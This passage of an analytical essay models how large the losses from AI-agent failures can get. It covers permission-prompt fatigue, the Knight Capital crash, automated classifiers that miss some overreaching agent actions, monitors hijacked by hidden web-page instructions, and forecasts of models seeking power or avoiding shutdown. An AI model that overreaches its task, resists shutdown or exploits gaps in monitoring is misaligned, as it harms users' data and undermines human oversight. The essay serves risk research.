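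Later figures suggest that people examine individual actions less closely than the February study might imply. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A high approval rate would be sensible if nearly all requests were harmless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do object when they think there is something worth reading. In the test with dangerous commands, people blocked about 17 percent of them early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

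People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study of agents that try to do more than their task requires. Participants who decided on requests as they came up approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40 percent). In the first randomised sample, participants who wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who used prompts alone. Fixed rules may be less tiring than constant prompts, but people find it hard to foresee what they should forbid.

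*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

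The quality of review also affects the tail. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, suggest making agents stop periodically until a person reauthorises them. If a person reviews the agent every $\tau$ hours and notices the damage with probability $q$ each time, the tail exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{g\,\tau}.$$

If reviews are hourly and the damage doubles every two hours, a reviewer who notices the problem 60 percent of the time gives a tail exponent of 2.6. The exponent falls to 0.42 at a detection rate of 13.6 percent and to 0.15 at 5 percent. These detection rates come from experiments on single actions, so they only illustrate the size of the effect. The formula also assumes that reviews are independent. A reviewer who misreads the situation once may well misread it again an hour later, which makes the tail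 even fatter.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A loss at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 shows what can happen when software acts quickly and nothing stops it automatically. The software sent share orders to exchanges and did not use AI. In late July, a technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). When the market opened on 1 August, a new type of order activated the old function. The function could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders.

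Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended bets on falling prices. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

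People had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty function, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw unusual positions building up in an account with a limit of 2 million dollars. The monitoring program displayed the positions but not the limit, and it could not halt trading. Noticing an incident does little good by itself, so $d$ in the formula has to be the rate at which somebody stops the damage.

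Staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse by activating the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide employees in such an incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It also concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident.

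As far as the SEC's account shows, the loss mostly grew with the number of orders and did not compound, except for a jump when the other servers became involved. Under the model, such a loss would have an exponential distribution. That distribution is thin-tailed, but the loss can still ruin a company if it accumulates at 10 million dollars a minute.

### Letting software do the watching

Knight's loss also supports the case for removing human checkpoints. A technician's oversight caused the initial fault, staff ignored the warnings, and their repair spread the fault. An automatic limit on Knight's total position could have halted trading long before anyone understood the problem. During the Flash Crash, a five-second automatic pause helped when no person could have reacted in time. If people approve almost everything out of habit, dropping their approval removes little protection, and software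 that monitors every action could raise $d$ considerably.

Anthropic made this argument when it introduced auto mode as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts, but the agent goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

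The comparison favours the product that Anthropic was promoting, and it wasn't a controlled experiment. Users chose their own mode, all the sessions had already been flagged, and a model graded the harm. The test with 1,053 people was better controlled, but they worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they probably took less care than an engineer would with her company's database. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is large enough that the classifier is very likely better than a tired user at spotting obviously dangerous commands.

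The classifier has more trouble with subtler actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

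The incidents a monitor misses affect the tail more than its average speed does. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor stops 89 percent of incidents within minutes and misses the other 11 percent completely. If the company has removed its human checkers and someone notices the missed incidents only after ten hours on average, the tail exponent is still 0.29. With damage doubling every two hours, about 1 incident in 34 grows a hundredfold. If people worked without the monitor and stopped incidents after an hour on average, only 1 in 590,000 would. If they worked behind the monitor and stopped the incidents it missed just as quickly, about 1 in 5.4 million would.

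Without people, automated monitoring can keep the tail thin only if something else quickly stops the incidents that the monitor misses. A second monitor helps if it misses different incidents. Shavit and colleagues warn that an input that makes an agent malfunction can also make its monitor malfunction. A hidden instruction on a web page, for example, might hijack both. Anthropic tries to prevent this by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the web pages and files the agent has read. But the classifier is also a version of Claude, so it may share other weaknesses with the agent.

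Monitoring must also keep pace with the agents. The exponent depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $g$, so speeding up agents tenfold fattens the tail as much as slowing discovery tenfold. If damage doubles every 12 minutes instead of every two hours, and people take an hour to stop it, the exponent falls to 0.29. People can't respond ten times faster to compensate, so automatic shutdown may be the only way to keep the exponent high at that speed. Shavit and colleagues suggest shutdown triggers that work like stock-market circuit breakers.

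People may still have to take over after an automatic shutdown, and their skills fade if they never do the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes regular practice without AI, and assigning oversight to people who don't benefit from approving the agent's work. Enough people also have to be available. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a loan-approval chatbot that normally fails 1 percent of the time, so a few employees can handle those cases. If a shared fault disables every copy, those employees face a hundred times their usual work. Because such failures are rare, the cost of keeping more staff ready would be hard to justify.

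## What evidence could tell a bounded tail from a fat one

Rare failures are hard to learn about from experience. Suppose a company tests an agent 10,000 times and sees no failures. If the agent fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This falls below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds about 3 in 10,000, so the company can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is lower than that. In general, the bound after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$. At a billion decisions a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300,000 failures a day.

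Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 3 billion clean trials, all typical of real use. Even then, the company would know nothing about how severe a failure could be, because a clean record contains no losses. The record is reassuring only to someone who already believes that the largest possible loss is small. If a failure can cost at most 1,000 dollars, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means an average loss of at most 30 cents per decision, but if the maximum is 10 million dollars, the average could be as high as 3,000 dollars.

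### Estimating a tail from recorded losses

Learning about severity requires incidents with known losses, preferably many of them. The most common method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest. An analyst sorts the losses so that $X_{(1)}$ is the largest, takes the top $k$, and compares each with the next one down, $X_{(k+1)}$:

$$\frac{1}{\hat{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

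If losses above a threshold follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold have an average of $1/\alpha$, so the reciprocal of the observed average estimates $\alpha$. For example, suppose the threshold is 1 million dollars and the five losses above it are 1.5, 2, 3, 6 and 40 million. The logarithms average 1.54, so the estimated exponent is 0.65, which would imply that the mean loss is infinite.

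The standard error is roughly $\hat{\alpha}/\sqrt{k}$, here 0.29, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.2. The mean is finite only if the exponent is above 1, so five losses can't settle whether it is. If the true exponent were 1.1, an analyst would need about 465 losses in the tail to rule out an exponent of 1. If the tail is the largest 5 percent of losses, the full record would have to contain about 9,300. Lowering the threshold adds data but also brings in ordinary losses that may not follow the power law.

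The Hill estimator also can't detect a bounded or thin tail, because it always returns a positive exponent. Applied to the top 1 percent of a large sample from an exponential distribution, it would give an exponent of about 5.5. The alternative is to fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold. Its shape parameter $\xi$ is negative for a bounded tail, zero for an exponential one and positive for a power law, so in principle estimating it would distinguish the three. But with 50 losses above the threshold, an estimate of 0.1 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which is consistent with a bounded tail, an exponential one or a power law with an exponent as low as 2.5.

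Lognormal tails are a further problem because they look like power laws over a limited range. The lognormal in the first section's example falls like a power law with an exponent of 1.25 near 100 dollars, about 1.8 near 1,000 dollars and about 2.3 near 10,000 dollars. In a record of 10,000 losses, both that lognormal and the Pareto distribution would produce about five above 1,000 dollars and probably none above 10,000 dollars. The difference would be clear in a record of a million losses, where the Pareto distribution would produce about 36 above 10,000 dollars and the lognormal about 4.

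*Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) tested 24 data sets that other people had thought might follow power laws, including city populations and the sizes of blackouts. For each one, they chose the threshold above which a power law fit the data most closely, simulated data from the fitted curve to see whether a fit that poor could arise by chance, and compared the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. They could firmly reject the power law in seven cases. In most of the others, they couldn't exclude all the alternatives. They found the power law truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text.

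For someone setting an insurance premium, which curve is right may not matter within the range of past losses, but it matters a great deal for larger losses, where nobody has data.

### One curve for a changing technology

These methods treat all the losses as draws from one fixed distribution, but AI systems and the permissions companies give them change every few months. For example, losses might be exponentially distributed in each of four years, with the same number of incidents each year and a mean loss that rises from 1,000 dollars in the first year to 10,000, 100,000 and then 1 million. No single year would have a heavy tail, but in the pooled record 57 percent of losses would exceed 10,000 dollars, 32 percent 100,000 and 9 percent 1 million. An analyst who ignored the dates could easily mistake this slow decline for a fat tail.

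The opposite mistake, taking a fat tail for a bounded one, is at least as likely. A register full of chatbot incidents may have a thin tail, but an insurer can learn very little from it about agents, which are still a small part of the record. Companies also change their systems after losses. Replit separated test databases from live ones after its agent deleted a live database, so that incident came from a distribution of losses that has since changed.

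Analysts can let the parameters vary with time, but they then have fewer losses for each period. If estimating one exponent takes hundreds of large losses, estimating how the exponent changes from year to year takes hundreds per year.

### Cyber losses as the nearest relative

Cyber losses are the closest analogue to AI losses that researchers have measured in quantity. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset from Advisen, an American company that gathers reports from news media, regulators and other public sources. The dataset contained 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792 of them, about 3 percent, included both a monetary loss and the details of the affected company that the analysis needed.

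The typical Hill estimate of the exponent was below 0.5 for nearly every type of incident and every industry. That is even lower than the 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang report for cyber losses, and an exponent that low would make the mean infinite. Some of the incidents involved no attacker and so look more like AI failures. These include 39 losses from errors in processing orders, purchases and similar records, with a median of $2.6 million and a mean of $86 million.

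The same researchers later cast doubt on how precise such estimates can be. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) uses a somewhat different selection of losses from the Advisen data. There are now 33 processing errors, and their mean loss is 49 million dollars, down from 86 million.

They also compared several ways of estimating the exponent. For the information industry, seven methods gave estimates from about 0.05 to 0.26. The six that gave 0.09 or more started from the industry's smallest recorded loss, 1 dollar, so they describe the whole distribution and not only its tail. The lowest of these six estimates can't be right for large losses. With an exponent of 0.09, about 90 of the industry's 668 losses should have exceeded 5 billion dollars, but the largest on record was 5 billion. With 0.26, about two should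 have. If a distribution gets steeper towards the top, as the lognormal does, the estimated exponent is lower when smaller losses are included.

Figures for the largest losses are also the least reliable. Peters and colleagues point out that figures of a billion dollars or more are often rounded, and that courts may award sums that nobody pays in full. A single large figure can change the result. In the five-loss example, deleting the loss of 40 million raises the estimated exponent from 0.65 to 1.0.

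Deleting the top loss overcorrects, because even an exaggerated loss was probably large. Trimmed versions of the Hill estimator ignore its exact size but still count it as at least as large as the second. In the example, the trimmed estimate is 0.69, close to the original. When Peters and colleagues applied trimming to the cyber data, the estimates still varied considerably with the number of losses removed, and the fair insurance premium varied with them.

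French police data suggest a thinner tail. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed complaints to the Gendarmerie, which polices mostly rural areas and the outskirts of towns. Of the 60,985 complaints with a positive loss, 3.4 percent involved losses above about 10,000 euros. They fitted a power law to these larger losses and found an exponent of 1.24, which would make the mean finite and the variance infinite. The estimate hardly changed when they left out a tenth of the data at a time, so it is stable, though the model could still be wrong.

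Their Hill estimate for the same tail was 1.04, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.82, so an infinite mean remained possible. That interval is oddly wide for a sample of about 2,070 losses above the threshold. The formula they cite would give a range of roughly 1.00 to 1.09, which excludes their own estimate of 1.24. At that level of precision, the choice of method affects the estimate more than chance variation in the data does.

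The French and American results may both be roughly right. People who complain to the Gendarmerie are mostly individuals and small businesses, and they can't lose billions. Advisen collects public reports, which disproportionately cover large companies and large losses. If the severity of a cyber incident depends on how much the victim has to lose, as the argument about firm sizes implies, a population of smaller victims should have fewer extreme losses.

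The cyber exponents are a reasonable starting point for a single agent's failures but a poor guide to failures that many copies share. An agent and an intruder with the same login can do much the same damage. But intruders look for valuable targets, while an agent makes mistakes wherever somebody has installed it, so its losses should be smaller on average. However, thousands of copies of one agent can make the same mistake at once, while most ordinary intruders can't be in thousands of companies at the same time.

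### Forecasting rare failures from tests

Developers can test a model for rare failures before release instead of waiting for losses. But an evaluation may contain a few thousand queries, while the released model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate failures at that larger scale by extrapolating from smaller tests.

Their method starts from the fact that a model doesn't always respond to a query in the same way. A query that produces a refusal 9,999 times may produce dangerous instructions the next time. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, and a developer can estimate it even when no harmful answer has appeared in ordinary testing. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score,

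$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and look at the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a nearly straight line at the top. They fit that line and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\ln p$ for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in a billion for the worst query in 100 and 1 in a million for the worst in 1,000. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast continues as follows.

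| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 million | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A model that looked safe on 1,000 queries could still, among a million queries, face one that draws a dangerous response about once in every 60 attempts. Even if each of a million queries had only a 1 in a million chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63 percent. Anthropic, where most of the team worked, explains in its summary that if people make enough attempts to get around a model's safeguards, one is likely to succeed.

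Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst probability. Across all their settings, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a lognormal shape.

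They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, though only in multiple-choice questions. None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. The test queries also always came from the same source as the queries they represented, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt to the model.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a case where the method fails. For real user prompts marked as toxic, the paper measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

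Their explanation is that the forecast depends on two conditions that may not hold. The line has to stay straight up to the scale of real use, which it doesn't for lognormal, Pareto or bounded tails. The evaluation also has to include the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If a rare kind of attack makes up 0.3 percent of queries, an evaluation with 44 queries has about an 87 percent chance of containing none. A line fitted to the other queries then carries little information about that attack, and a better forecasting method can't fix this because the information isn't in the data.

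They therefore changed the model instead, fine-tuning it to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model on the forecast's error. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and 14-fold for a small agent that had to avoid traps on a grid. On the toxic prompts, where the original problem was real and not designed for the experiment, a gentler version of the training reduced it only 3.2-fold. Since these are squared errors, the typical error shrank by factors of about 8, 4 and 2.

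In one of their experiments, training without a safeguard made the model more predictable but also more dangerous. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. They prevented this by ignoring any part of the training signal that would have raised a query's risk. With that rule, training also made the worst leaks far less likely, so forecasts can become accurate without making the model less safe. They have trained language models only up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

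Other researchers avoid extrapolation by making rare failures common and then correcting for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling. The method alters a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful outputs more often, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each output by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If an output has a probability of 1 in 10 in the unsafe version and 1 in a million in the original, each occurrence counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure. A few hundred samples can then replace millions. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This is a fair worry for an agent with working tools, but less so for a model that only produces text in a laboratory.

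### A chance of failure is not a size of harm

An elicitation probability is the chance that a query causes a failure, and it can't exceed 1. Severity is measured in dollars or deaths, and a failure with a probability of 0.9 may do no harm. A steep rise in the worst elicitation probability means that the number of failures $N$ will grow faster than expected from the tests, but it doesn't change the distribution of severity $X$. A developer could forecast perfectly how often an agent will issue a wrong deletion command without knowing whether the command will delete a test copy or a hospital's records.

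Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, come a little closer to measuring severity. They study models that produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing time. Answer length therefore measures a real harm, and the probability that an answer exceeds a given length is a survival function, the kind of function used to define a tail.

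Eshra and colleagues reach the rare long answers in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those with the longest answers, create similar prompts, and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, and after three rounds 20 of 100 prompts reach the target length, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 2 in 10,000. Some estimates needed only 200 queries. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not show how often ordinary users would see such answers. A limit on answer length also caps the damage, so these tails are bounded.

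Agents are also harder to assess because a model may behave differently when it can act. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. A working agent receives long streams of messages and files in which nobody points out the dilemma. It can choose from many more actions than the two or three in a typical question, and it sees the results of each action before taking the next. They admit that their evidence is preliminary and that the answers might still predict behaviour. Even then, they note, safety would depend on an output's effects on the world, which no test of outputs alone can measure.

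A test of severity would have to include the systems an agent can damage. A company could copy its systems, give an agent the permissions it has in real use, introduce errors, and record what the agent destroys and how much the backups restore. For one company, fifty such exercises would give a fairly good estimate of how much of the value within the agent's reach is lost and how much can't be recovered. They would not show how that value varies from one company to another, and this variation could produce a fat tail.

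### What expert judgement can add

When losses are scarce, risk analysts ask experts. Malavasi and colleagues explain that banks have long done this for operational risk. Past losses alone can't account for a changing environment, so the Basel II banking rules required a bank's own model to combine its past losses with losses at other banks, scenarios, and factors that describe its business and controls.

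Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes something similar for AI. An analyst starts with the loss distribution of a comparable process, such as a conventional warehouse robot, and adds a small probability $\varepsilon$ of an extreme failure with a heavy-tailed loss. This gives a mixture like the one for caps that sometimes fail. The analyst then updates the parameters as real losses arrive. This is a sensible way to organise what people know, but it can't settle whether the tail is fat. The extreme part has a heavy tail because the analyst chose one, and raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 makes the largest losses ten times as likely. Correcting a bad choice would require data on rare losses that nobody has seen.

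Surveying more experts improves an estimate less when their errors are correlated. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A Delphi study of AI risk in late 2025 included 272 experts. If their errors were independent, the average of their estimates would be about 16 times as precise as a single estimate. But experts read the same papers and discuss the same incidents, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation between any two experts' errors were only 0.3, the average would be about as precise as one from 3.3 independent experts. Correlated errors also make a fleet of identical AI systems riskier than its size suggests.

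Disagreement among experts is informative because uncertainty about the tail exponent makes the tail fatter. Suppose half of a panel believes that severity has a tail exponent of 0.7 and the other half believes it is 1.5. Averaging the exponents gives 1.1, and a loss of more than 1,000 times the minimum then has a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 250. For a loss of more than a million times the minimum, the second method gives a probability about 125 times as high as the first. Averaging the probabilities is the correct method if either half might be right. If only the panel's median is published, readers can't see the disagreement that makes the tail fatter.

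Experts can probably explain mechanisms better than they can estimate the tail exponent. A database engineer can tell whether the same credential gives access to both the live data and the backups, and a grid operator knows which failures would spread. Such answers can reveal a shared cause of failure or a missing limit on losses before any loss occurs, and other people can check them.

### Measuring the mechanisms instead of waiting

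Judging by cyber losses, direct evidence would accumulate slowly. The MIT AI Incident Tracker contains 1,498 incidents. If usable loss figures were as rare there as in the Advisen data on cyber losses, about 43 incidents would have one, and the largest tenth would be four losses.

Companies can learn more quickly from the quantities that shape the tail, because they can estimate many of them from ordinary incidents. One is the branching ratio $R$ of a network of agents. If every cascade starts with one failure and contains $1/(1-R)$ failures on average, then $R$ is the share of failures caused by another failure. A company that logged 10,000 failures and traced 9,000 of them to an earlier one could estimate $R$ at 0.9, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.88 to 0.92. That would rule out an $R$ of 0.99, at which very large cascades are far more common. The company could do this without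 having seen a large cascade, although $R$ might be higher on a day when the agents all receive false information.

Time to discovery works in much the same way. Where damage compounds, the tail exponent is the rate at which people stop incidents divided by the rate at which damage grows. A hundred ordinary incidents are enough to estimate the stopping rate to within about 20 percent. But undiscovered incidents are missing from the record, so the average time to discovery will look too short. Many near misses are missing too, because people notice them mainly when someone or something intervened.

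Comparing losses across agents with different levels of permission would directly test the argument that losses inherit the tail of firm sizes. If agents with access to ten times as much cause losses ten times as large, the argument holds. If losses level off, better protection at large firms is offsetting the wider access. The test requires a few hundred losses of all sizes and a record of what each agent could access, which companies rarely keep.

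Reporting rules will make some of this public, though they mostly cover serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which keeps individual reports confidential and publishes anonymised summaries. Under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems also go to authorities rather than the public. US listed companies must disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors. According to Malavasi and colleagues, the US health department must publish breaches of unprotected health data that affect 500 or more people, but the number of people affected doesn't measure the financial loss.

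All of these rules have a reporting threshold, so the public record will contain the large incidents but not the thousands of small ones needed for comparison. None requires companies to report ordinary agent failures along with the agent's permissions. Aviation handles near misses better, because American pilots can report them confidentially to a system run by NASA. The table lists the evidence to look for and who could supply it.

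| Observation | Would favour bounded or thin-tailed harm | Would favour fat-tailed harm | Who holds the data | Will reporting rules release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss sizes by level of permission | Losses level off as agents get wider access | Losses grow in proportion to the value within reach | Companies that use agents, and their insurers | Mostly not; large losses may become public, but not the permissions |
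| Near misses | Caps stopped them, and little was at stake | Luck or one alert person stopped them, and a great deal was at stake | Developers, companies that use agents, and testers such as AISI | Rarely; most disclosures are voluntary |
| Branching ratios in live agent networks | $R$ stays well below 1 as networks grow | $R$ approaches 1 as networks grow or speed up | Companies that run the networks | No |
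| Joint failure rates across copies | Copies fail together about as often as chance predicts | Many copies fail on the same day, or share a flaw for months | Model developers and cloud companies | Partly; outages are visible, but shared wrong answers often aren't |
| Time to discovery | People find large or growing damage within minutes or hours | Compounding damage runs for days, or size makes no difference | Developers and victims | Partly; some incident reports give dates |
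| How often caps fail | Separate caps almost never fail together, even in deliberate tests | One key, fault or attack disables several caps | Companies that use agents, and security testers | Only when the failure leads to a serious incident |
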